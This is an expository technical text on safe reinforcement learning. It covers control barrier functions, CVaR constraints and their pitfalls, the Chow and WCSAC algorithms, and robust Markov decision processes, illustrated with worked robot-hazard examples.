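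Control barrier functions deal with this by restricting how quickly the system can approach danger. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or more in safe states, and allows only actions that satisfy a condition such as

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge0.9\,h(s_t).$$

If $h$ is the distance to a hazard, a robot one metre away can move no closer than 90 centimetres in the next step. Since $h$ never becomes negative, the robot never enters the hazard. For a robot with momentum, $h$ usually has to include speed and braking ability as well as distance. The designer needs a model of the robot's motion to predict $s_{t+1}$ and has to choose $h$ so that some action always satisfies the condition.

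Mestres and colleagues point out that such filters can guarantee the safety of the combined system but do not find the best policy under a constraint. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the robot can slide into a hazard even though the filter approved every action.

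## Conditional value at risk: the average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average episode cost over the worst α share of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming calculated CVaR at α = 10% when they averaged the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR reflects how much harm the bad episodes do. An agent can also estimate it from experience, without the model of the robot's motion that a safety filter needs.

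Conditional value at risk comes from finance. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with the first methods for optimising it, which proved effective for investment portfolios (*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, 2015). It has since become a gold standard in banking regulations, according to Hau, Delage and colleagues (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

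### From value at risk to CVaR

The calculation starts from the value at risk, the quantity that a chance constraint limits:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z:\Pr(C>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

Measured by value at risk at α = 5%, Policy B is safer than Policy A. A's value at risk is 25, while B's is 0 because its disasters happen in only 2.5% of episodes.

CVaR averages the value at risk over all shares up to α:

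$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(C)\,d\beta.$$

For Policy B, $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ is 1,000 when β is below 2.5% and 0 from 2.5% to 5%, so its CVaR at 5% is 500. In a typical set of 1,000 episodes, the worst 50 would be 25 disasters and 25 episodes with no cost. Policy A has a CVaR of 25 at every tail fraction, while Policy B's falls from 1,000 at 1% to 250 at 10% and 25 at 100%, where CVaR is the mean.

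Many papers describe CVaR as the average cost of episodes at or above the value at risk. This is correct if costs vary continuously, but not for Policy B. Its value at risk is 0 and all its episodes cost at least that much, so the average would cover every episode and equal 25. The integral covers only the worst 5%, including just enough of the episodes tied at 0 to reach that share.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that needs only an expectation and one extra number, ν:

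$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(C-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't. Raising ν by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about $\Pr(C>\nu)/\alpha$ from the second. The total therefore falls until the share of episodes with a cost above ν drops to α, and then rises, so the value at risk minimises it. At that point the second term is the average amount by which the cost of the worst episodes exceeds ν, and adding ν gives their average cost.

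For Policy B at 5%, and any ν between 0 and 1,000, the expression is

$$\nu+20\times0.025\,(1{,}000-\nu)=500+0.5\,\nu,$$

which is smallest at ν = 0 and again gives 500. A wrong choice of ν makes the result too high, never too low. So if an agent keeps the expression within budget for any value of ν, the CVaR is within budget too.

### What a CVaR budget allows

CVaR is never lower than the value at risk or the mean. A limit of 25 on CVaR at 5% therefore guarantees that the average cost is at most 25 and that at most 5% of episodes have a cost above 25.

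A limit on the mean gives a much weaker guarantee about the tail. Since costs are never negative, the worst episodes can contribute at most the entire mean, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$. With a mean of 25, this bound is 500, which is Policy B's CVaR. A designer could ensure a CVaR of at most 25 by lowering the limit on the mean to 1.25, but that would rule out Policy A, even though its CVaR is already 25.

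Limiting CVaR can also change which policy is best. In the earlier CMDP example, the robot can play safe (no reward, no cost), take a risky option (reward 100, cost 1,000) or make a careful crossing (reward 2.4, cost 25). With a limit of 25 on average cost, the best policy takes the risky option in 2.5% of episodes and earns an average reward of 2.5, but its CVaR at 5% is 500. If the limit of 25 applies to CVaR instead, a policy that mixes the safe and risky options can take the risky one in at most 0.125% of episodes, for an expected reward of 0.125. The careful crossing has a CVaR of 25 and earns 2.4, so it is the best policy under this limit.

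Within the tail, however, CVaR has the same weakness as the mean. A policy that costs 500 in 5% of episodes has the same CVaR as Policy B, whose disasters are half as common and twice as bad. Even a CVaR limit of 25 at the 5% level allows a 1,000-step disaster in one episode out of 800. A designer who cannot accept that must choose a smaller tail fraction or add a second constraint.

### Coherence

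In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties that a measure of risk ρ should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of costs, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if one policy never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation:** adding a fixed cost $m$ to every outcome raises the risk by $m$.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
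- **Subadditivity:** the risk of a total is no higher than the sum of the separate risks, $\rho(C_1+C_2)\le\rho(C_1)+\rho(C_2)$.

Value at risk fails the last of these. Suppose three robots independently follow Policy B. Each has a value at risk of 0 at 5%, and so do any two of them together, because the chance of at least one disaster between them is 4.9%. With three robots that chance is 7.3%, so the value at risk of their total cost is 1,000. An operator who checked each robot's value at risk separately would miss this risk. The CVaR of the total is about 1,037, less than the sum of the three robots' CVaRs (1,500).

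The mean and the maximum also have all four properties, even though they are at opposite extremes of caution, so coherence alone isn't enough to choose a measure.

Two older measures of risk are not coherent. A limit on variance penalizes a policy for episodes with unusually low costs. For example, a policy with a cost of 25 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half never does worse than Policy A, but its standard deviation is 12.5 while A's is 0, so a strict enough limit would reject it. Exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson applied to Markov decision processes in 1972, gives rapidly increasing weight to higher costs. In units of cost, the measure is $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$, where β sets the aversion to risk. Policy A scores 25 for any β, while Policy B scores 42 at β = 0.001 and 631 at β = 0.01. Chow and colleagues remark that choosing β is often difficult.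 A tail fraction of 5% is easier to explain to the people who will live with the robot.

### CVaR as the worst reweighting of episodes

CVaR also has a dual form, in which an imaginary adversary makes bad episodes more likely. The adversary multiplies the probability of each episode by a weight ξ between 0 and 1/α. The weights must average 1, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. For any such weights and any ν,

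$$\mathbb{E}[\xi C]=\nu+\mathbb{E}[\xi(C-\nu)]\le\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, so no reweighted average can exceed the CVaR. The adversary can reach it by giving the worst α share of episodes the maximum weight and all others a weight of zero. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi C]:\ 0\le\xi\le1/\alpha,\ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1\big\}.$$

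At α = 5%, the adversary can make any episode up to 20 times as likely. Under Policy B, this raises the chance of a disaster from 2.5% to 50% and the average cost to 500. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a perturbation budget and point out that the adversary can only reweight events that already have some probability. A limit on CVaR also protects against model errors that stay within those bounds.

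### Why the best plan can look wrong halfway

CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that minimises it at the start may no longer look best halfway through. Such plans can violate Bellman's principle of optimality.

Suppose that the robot crosses an icy floor in 5% of episodes and a dry one, where it incurs no cost, in the other 95%. On ice, it can cross slowly or quickly. Crossing slowly always incurs a cost of 100. Crossing quickly carries a 10% chance of a slip, which incurs a cost of 800, and otherwise incurs no cost. The designer wants the lowest CVaR at 5%.

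| Plan for ice | CVaR before the episode starts | CVaR once the robot is on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Slow crossing: always 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quick crossing: 800 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 80 | 800 |

Before the episode starts, the icy episodes are the worst 5%, so the CVaR is the average cost on ice, which is lower for the quick crossing. If the robot encounters ice and recalculates, the worst 5% of the possible outcomes are now all slips. The quick crossing then has a CVaR of 800, so the robot rejects it. A robot that recalculates at every stage has a CVaR of 100 measured from the start, whereas keeping to the quick crossing would have given 80.

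The middle column shows static CVaR, which applies once, to the total cost of the episode. Nested CVaR applies at every stage, to that stage's cost plus the nested CVaR of everything after it. On ice, the slow crossing has the lower nested CVaR, and a planner using nested CVaR from the start makes the same choice, so the inconsistency disappears.

The drawback of nested CVaR is that its value is hard to interpret. The quick crossing has a nested risk of 800 even from the start. This is the average over the worst 5% of the worst 5%, or 0.25% of episodes. With ten random stages, the share of episodes being averaged could shrink to about one in ten trillion. In a 1,000-step episode, a nested limit can therefore come close to a limit on the maximum cost.

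The agent can keep static CVaR and still plan in stages if its state carries extra information. Chow and colleagues, drawing on work by Bäuerle and Ott, explain that an optimal policy needs only the time, the current state and the cost so far. Their version adds a counter $s$ to the state, which works like the remaining budget in Sauté RL but starts at ν instead of the budget. At the end of the episode, the agent incurs a penalty proportional to $(-s)^+/\alpha$, where $(-s)^+$ is the overshoot in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed ν, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. In the ice example with ν = 0, the expected penalty on ice is 20 × 80 = 1,600 for the quick crossing and 20 × 100 = 2,000 for the slow one, so the robot prefers the quick crossing both at the start and on the ice.

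They also write that the optimal policy under a CVaR constraint need not randomise. This is true if the agent only minimises CVaR, but a limit on CVaR can make randomisation worthwhile. Without the careful crossing in the CMDP example, the best policy under a CVaR limit of 25 would take the risk in 0.125% of episodes, whereas the only deterministic policy within the limit would earn nothing.

### A shortcut that overestimates safety

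Many researchers considered it inefficient to track the cost so far, because it is a continuous quantity with no natural upper limit. A 2015 paper by Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed tracking the tail fraction instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the dual form, if the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to state $s'$ by $\xi(s')$, the tail fraction in that state becomes $\alpha\,\xi(s')$. In the ice example, the adversary makes ice 20 times as likely, so the tail fraction there rises from 5% to 100%. The robot then considers only average cost, as the original plan requires.

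The 2015 algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and picks the best action for each combination of state and tail fraction. Several later algorithms used the same recursion, and others applied it to problems such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues proved that the 2015 algorithm can give the wrong answer, however finely it divides the tail fractions.

Their counterexample has a single decision. It uses rewards, so CVaR is the average of the lowest outcomes, here the lowest 50%, and higher is better. Each episode begins in one of two equally likely states. In the first, the agent always receives 10. In the second, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

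If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of episodes pays 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the losses (20% of all episodes) and some of the episodes that pay 10 (30%), for an average of

$$\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10}{0.5}=-14.$$

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4. The recursion lets the adversary choose a probability ζ for the state with the decision, then picks the agent's best reply to that ζ. Up to ζ = 0.6, the best reply is the sure option, whose value of $10-10\zeta$ falls as ζ rises. Above 0.6, the best reply is the gamble, whose value of $90\zeta-50$ rises with ζ. The adversary therefore chooses ζ = 0.6, where both options are worth 4. No real policy achieves a CVaR of 4, because the agent has to commit to an action before the adversary chooses the weights.

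The error can also lead to the wrong action. In a second example with three actions, one action has a true CVaR of 50, but the recursion selects one of the other two, which has an estimated CVaR of 100 but a true CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues show that similar failures can occur at any tail fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Methods that track the accumulated reward or cost do not have this problem. For value at risk, a corrected recursion of the same kind works.

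To find the cause, Godbout and Durand studied policies whose actions depend on the tail fraction. They proved that the recursion's value for such a policy is never lower than its true CVaR, so with rewards, any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values are equal only if the tail fractions at which the policy acts are consistent with a single worst reweighting of whole episodes. In the counterexample, the recursion values both the sure option and the gamble at 4, so it may return the gamble, whose true value is −14.

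Godbout and Durand also constructed a problem in which no single policy that tracks the tail fraction is optimal for every initial tail fraction. Their proof covers deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't count on training one policy and deciding later how cautious it should be, which was part of the appeal of tracking the tail fraction. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each tail fraction of interest.

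### Training on the tail

Chow and colleagues put the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula inside a Lagrangian method. In the notation used so far, they look for a saddle point of

$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda)=J(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]-d\Big).$$

Their policy-gradient algorithm collects a batch of complete episodes and makes three updates:

- It raises ν if more than a share α of the episodes reached it, and lowers ν if fewer did, so that ν tracks the value at risk.
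- It changes the policy to increase reward, while making the actions in episodes above ν less likely. The strength of this correction is proportional to the excess $C-\nu$.
- It adjusts the multiplier λ as usual, but with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

In the policy update, an episode that exceeds ν by 500 counts 100 times as much as one that exceeds it by 5, whereas training on a probability gives every failed episode the same effect. The threshold ν adjusts fastest and the multiplier slowest. Under standard conditions, including a limit on episode length and the existence of a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy.

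Chow and colleagues also developed actor-critic versions, in which a second learned function, the critic, estimates future costs from the current state and the counter $s$. The agent can then update its policy after every step, and these updates are less noisy than those based on whole episodes. The convergence proof is weaker because it assumes that the agent samples states according to the discounted occupancy measure, which an agent that simply runs its policy doesn't do.

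The first experiment was a buying problem. The price of an item starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The buyer has up to 20 steps, and each step of waiting costs 0.1. The total cost is both the objective and the constrained quantity, and its CVaR at 5% must not exceed 3. The chance-constrained versions allow a cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of episodes. Chow and colleagues tested each trained policy on 10,000 episodes.

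| Method | Average cost | Value at risk, 5% | CVaR, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
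| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, ν updated every step | 1.33 | 1.28 | 2.15 |

All three CVaR-constrained policies met the limit of 3, but two of them raised the average cost much less than the third. The policy-gradient version raised it by 70%, while the actor-critic version that updates ν at every step raised it by 19%. All three ended well below the limit, which means they raised the average cost more than they had to. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima.

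The actor-critic with a chance constraint kept its value at risk below 3, as required, but its CVaR of 4.01 was worse than that of the unconstrained actor-critic. The agent made harmful episodes rarer, and the ones that remained were more harmful.

The second experiment used an Adobe simulator of advertising on a large company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 visits and had to keep the average number of discounted clicks in the worst 5% of cases above 0.12. The policy-gradient method raised this average from 0.037 to 0.126, while mean clicks fell by 28%. The actor-critic raised it from 0 to 0.137, while mean clicks fell by 56%.

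These figures are hard to reconcile with the definitions. A user who clicks once within 15 visits has a discounted total of at least 0.75. If the worst 5% of users had a positive average, at least one of them must have clicked, and everyone in the other 95% must have clicked too. The mean would then be above 0.7, but the reported means are 0.287 and 0.253. The buying problem is therefore the better evidence.

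### The cost of learning from rare episodes

At a tail fraction of 5%, only the worst five episodes in a batch of 100 affect the safety part of the policy update, while all 100 affect the reward part. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled episodes for the buying problem and a million for the advertising problem, though both problems are tiny by the standards of robotics.

CVaR estimates can be noisy. Policy B has a true CVaR of 500, but about 8% of 100-episode batches contain no disaster, and from these the agent would estimate a CVaR of 0. Another 11% contain at least five disasters, which fill the whole tail and give an estimate of 1,000. A multiplier that responds to these estimates will swing up and down even if the policy never changes.

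The problem is worse if the designer applies CVaR to the return instead of a separate cost. The agent then learns only from its least successful episodes. If it discovers a much better way to do the task, the episodes in which it succeeds fall outside the tail and don't affect the update.

One remedy is importance sampling, which Chow and colleagues list as future work. The designer makes dangerous conditions more common during training, then weights the episodes so that the averages stay correct. In the ice example, a simulator could start half of all episodes on ice instead of 5%, then give each icy episode a weight of 0.1 and each dry one a weight of 1.9. A batch of 100 would then have about 50 icy episodes to learn from instead of five. This only works if the designer knows how common the conditions really are and can control them, which rules out a robot learning in a real warehouse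 where the designer can't add ice.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Another way to reduce the number of episodes is to assume a shape for the cost distribution. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, took this approach in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages the policy to vary its actions. Two extra networks estimate the mean $Q_C$ and variance $V_C$ of the discounted cost still to come from each state and action. The algorithm then treats this cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula:

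$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx Q_C+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The fraction is about 1.8 at a tail fraction of 10%, 0.8 at 50% and 0.2 at 90%. A Lagrange multiplier then keeps this estimate within the budget, as it would for average cost.

Every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the worst episodes. But the resulting CVaR is only as accurate as the normal approximation. For Policy B, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 156, the formula gives a CVaR of 347 at 5%, but the true value is 500. At 1% it gives 441, less than half the true value of 1,000.

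Although the algorithm has "worst case" in its name, it limits a CVaR, so it doesn't cap the harm in the most harmful episode. Even the most cautious policies in the experiments had some unsafe runs.

Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point robot in two Safety Gym environments, with a budget of 15, three seeds and 3 million steps per run. They published detailed test results for the simpler environment, in which the goal and a hazard have fixed positions. They tested each algorithm in 300 runs.

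| Algorithm | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average cost, met its budget of 15 in almost the same way as Policy B. The worst tenth of its runs accounted for 99% of its total cost. Their average cost was more than nine times the budget and two and a half times the same figure for the agent with no constraint. This is one of the clearest measured examples of a policy that is safe on average but dangerous in the tail. Worst-Case SAC at α = 10% reduced the average cost of the worst tenth to 14.3, within the budget, but had the lowest return of the six.

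It is less clear that the improvement came from looking at the tail. Worst-Case SAC at 10% had a tenth of SAC-Lagrangian's average cost and a tenth of its tail cost, so its costs were just as concentrated in the worst runs. An average-cost method with a budget of 1.5 might have done equally well, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. The result at 90% is also suspicious. That version adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, so it should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian, yet it had less than a third of the cost and twice the return. With three seeds, one bad training run could explain much of that gap.

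A network can also learn the shape of the distribution instead of assuming one. In Zhang and Weng's *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the network takes a probability as input and outputs the corresponding quantile. Averaging these quantiles over the tail gives the CVaR. The method accepts limits on variance, CVaR and other measures. Zhang and Weng note that Lagrangian methods could already handle CVaR, while CPO and two later algorithms, IPO and PCPO, accept only limits on expected cost.

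Zhang and Weng calculate a CVaR for each starting state and then average over starting states. They describe this as the more cautious choice, and it is more cautious than taking the CVaR of an average over starting states. But each episode has only one starting state, so their measure can be much lower than the CVaR of actual episodes. If the robot always crosses the ice slowly, the CVaR is 100 from an icy start and 0 from a dry one. Averaging over starting states gives 5, while the CVaR over all episodes is 100. Worst-Case SAC has a similar gap because it also estimates a separate distribution for each state and adjusts its multiplier using an average over states. In a benchmark that shuffles its layout before every run, differences between starting states may be a large part of the risk.

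Training with a CVaR constraint also does not guarantee that the resulting policy satisfies it. In Tangri and Calliess's 2026 tests on EcoAnt, policies trained with CVaR-CPO exceeded the cost threshold in 3.8% of episodes. If every policy's CVaR at a 2% tail fraction had stayed within that threshold, at most 2% of episodes would have exceeded it.

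## Robust Markov decision processes: the worst case over models

As the tail fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst episode that could possibly happen. Heger's 1994 criterion judges a policy by that cost directly. The lowest worst-case cost an agent can achieve from state $s$ satisfies

$$W(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{s':\,P(s'|s,a)>0}W(s')\Big].$$

Here the agent assumes the worst of the possible next states $s'$, whereas an ordinary planner would average over them. Only whether a state's probability is zero matters, so a one-in-a-billion accident counts as much as one that happens every day.

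Suppose each time the robot moves, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a wheel jams and leaves it in a hazard for the rest of the episode. A robot that moves for all 1,000 steps has an expected cost of at most 0.001. Its worst possible cost is 1,000, so under a worst-case budget of 25 the robot is not allowed to move at all. If a passing cart could also push a parked robot into a hazard, every policy would have a worst case of about 1,000. No policy would then meet the budget, and the designer could not use the worst case to choose between them. Collecting data would not help, because a million safe episodes do not prove that an accident is impossible.

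Control engineers avoid this by setting bounds on the disturbances they want to withstand, an approach that Wang and Chapman say has had tremendous success in aerospace. A designer could set the bounds to exclude the jammed wheel, but that would treat a very unlikely event as impossible. Robust Markov decision processes keep the probabilities and let them vary within limits.

### Averages under the worst model

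In a robust Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy with the best expected return under the worst model in the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. A robust cost constraint has the same form:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_P(\pi),\qquad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_{C,P}(\pi)\le d.$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces robust MDPs back to 1973 but says they became an active field only in the mid-2000s. Two 2005 papers, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, established the version that most later work builds on. Iyengar aimed to make the best policy less sensitive to ambiguity in the transition probabilities, as quoted by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

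Suppose Policy B's disasters come from a wheel slip on the first step, and the designer knows only that the chance of a slip is between 1% and 5%. B's expected cost is then between 10 and 50. Under the worst model it is 50, so B exceeds the budget of 25. Policy A costs 25 whatever the chance of a slip, so it meets the budget.

B fails here because its disaster rate is uncertain, not because its disasters are severe. If the designer knew the chance of a slip was exactly 2.5%, B would pass. The table adds this case and a policy whose cost is 20 in every episode on a normal floor and 40 in every episode on a slippery one.

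| Policy | Expected cost, best estimate | Expected cost, worst model | CVaR at 5%, best estimate | CVaR at 5%, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Policy B, slip chance 1–5%, best estimate 2.5% | 25 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Policy B, slip chance known to be 2.5% | 25 | 25 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost depends on the floor | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

A robust limit of 25 on expected cost allows a policy that has a disaster in one episode out of 40. A limit of 25 on CVaR under the best estimate of the model allows a policy that goes over budget in every episode if the floor turns out to be slippery. A designer who worries about both rare disasters and errors in the model can limit CVaR under the worst model, as in the last column. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) combines CVaR and robustness in this way.

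### The robust Bellman equation

To find the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost, start with a fixed policy $\pi$. Its worst-case cost from state $s$ is

$$V^\pi(s)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi_P(s')\Big],$$

where $V^\pi_P$ is the expected cost under model $P$. The model appears twice, in the next transition and in everything that follows. The model that makes the next transition worst may not be the one that makes the later steps worst, so in general the calculation does not split into stages.

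It does split if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities out of each state can vary independently of those out of the others. In symbols, $\mathcal P$ is a product of separate sets $\mathcal P_s$, one for each state.

Grand-Clément explains the consequence by treating the choice of model as a second decision problem. An imaginary adversary visits the same states as the robot. Its action in state $s$ is to pick the transition probabilities from $\mathcal P_s$, and its reward is the robot's cost. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and in such a process some stationary policy is best from every starting state at once. For the adversary, a stationary policy is simply one model in $\mathcal P$. One model is therefore the worst from every state, so $V^\pi$ can replace $V^\pi_P$ on the right-hand side. If the robot then chooses its action probabilities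 to minimise the result, we get the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \max_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'|a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

An agent can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly putting the latest guess into the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most $x$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma x$ after one update, because averaging, maximising and minimising cannot enlarge a difference. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution. At $\gamma=0.99$, 69 updates are enough to halve the error.

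In many applications the adversary can also choose separately for each action, a property known as $(s,a)$-rectangularity. The robot then has no reason to randomise, and the equation becomes

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Suppose the robot must choose between a corridor with a fixed cost of 25 and one with a cost of 1,000 if it slips and zero otherwise. If the best estimate of the chance of a slip is 2%, an ordinary planner takes the second corridor, which has an expected cost of 20. If that chance could be as high as 5%, the robust equation uses 5%, which raises the second corridor's expected cost to 50, so a robust planner takes the first corridor.

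When the sets are only independent between states, the best policy may have to randomise. It may also need a memory unless each set $\mathcal P_s$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément shows this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. The two possible models differ in which action leads to the reward. A stationary policy can do no better than toss a coin every time, which gives a worst-case return of 24.9 at $\gamma=0.99$. An agent with a memory can toss the coin once, see which model it is in, and pick the rewarded action from then on, for a return of 49.3. Memory gives no advantage if the set also includes every mixture of the two models, because in one mixture both actions lead to the reward half the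 time and the agent has nothing to learn.

### What rectangularity costs

Rectangular sets often contain models that could not occur. Suppose a robot crosses a floor whose grip is unknown but the same everywhere. If the grip is low, the robot slides into a hazard at a bend, and if it is high, the robot tips over when it brakes at a door. Each accident has a cost of 20, so the total is 20 on every possible floor, within the budget of 25. A rectangular set lets the adversary combine low grip at the bend with high grip at the door, for a total of 40, so the designer would reject a policy that is within budget on every possible floor.

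Without rectangularity, the calculation can become intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case result of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément gives a short proof of this kind, adapted from Goh and co-authors. It uses a map of towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home and receives a reward of 1 on each visit there, so the adversary tries to keep the traveller away for as long as possible. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1. This rule links the towns, so the set is not rectangular. It also means that the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of towns. The adversary can reach the lowest conceivable reward only if some route visits every town exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether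 such a route exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is too.

In that proof, evaluating a policy is the hard part. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that even when evaluation is easy, it can be NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is close to the lowest possible. Their uncertainty set is a finite list of models, so an agent can find a policy's worst case by checking each model in turn. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a similar result for policies that do not randomise.

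One intermediate structure is $r$-rectangularity, in which the transition probabilities in every state are fixed mixtures of $r$ shared distributions, and the adversary alters each distribution separately. Transition probabilities in states that share a distribution then change together, and planning remains efficient.

A designer might also try to reduce caution by minimising the largest regret over the models instead of the worst expected cost. Regret is the gap between a policy's result under a model and the best result any policy could achieve under that model. This objective stops the agent from preparing only for models in which every policy does badly. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, so the rectangularity that makes the worst expected cost tractable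 does not make every robust objective tractable.

### CVaR as a limited supply of bad luck

The dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary makes bad episodes up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely, already suggests a link with robustness. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, express this link in terms of transition probabilities. At step $t$, the adversary multiplies the probability of the transition that occurs by a factor $\delta_t$, and the altered probabilities must still add up to 1. Along every possible path, the factors must satisfy

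$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta.$$

The theorem states that the highest expected cost the adversary can cause is the CVaR of the original cost at a tail fraction of $1/\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)=\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}[C],$$

where $\hat P$ is the altered model. A tail fraction of 5% corresponds to $\eta=20$.

This follows from the weight that the dual form gives each whole episode. Let $\delta_t$ be the average weight of the episodes still possible after step $t$, divided by the same average before that step. When we multiply these ratios along a path, everything cancels except the episode's weight, which is at most $1/\alpha=\eta$. Conversely, any permitted factors multiply to give permitted weights.

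In the paper, each factor depends only on the time, the current state and the next state. The equality holds in general only if the adversary can also respond to the cost so far, because the same transition can belong to the worst 5% after a high-cost start but not after a low-cost one. Adding the running cost to the state lets the adversary do so.

The product rule gives the adversary one budget for the whole episode. If the robot passes through ten doorways with an independent 1% chance of a slip at each, the expected number of slips is 0.1. A rectangular set that lets the adversary multiply the chance by 20 at every doorway raises each chance to 20% and the expected number to 2. If the product of the factors along any path can be at most 20, the highest expected number is about 1.09, which is also the CVaR at 5%.

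Chow and colleagues point out that Osogami had already linked the more cautious version, a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set, to risk. It is equivalent to applying a risk measure again at every stage, as nested CVaR does. In the doorway example, nested CVaR at 5% is also 2.

The choice of tail fraction, not evidence about the robot, determines the set of model errors that a CVaR limit covers. A designer who has measured how often the wheels slip can do better by building the set from that data.

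### Choosing the set from data

Most applications start with an estimate $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities and include every model within some distance of it:

$$\mathcal P=\{P:\ D(P_s,\hat P_s)\le\epsilon_s\ \text{for every state } s\}.$$

The distance $D$ may be the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities (the $\ell_1$ distance), the KL divergence or one of several others. The radius $\epsilon_s$ can be smaller in states where the robot has collected more data.

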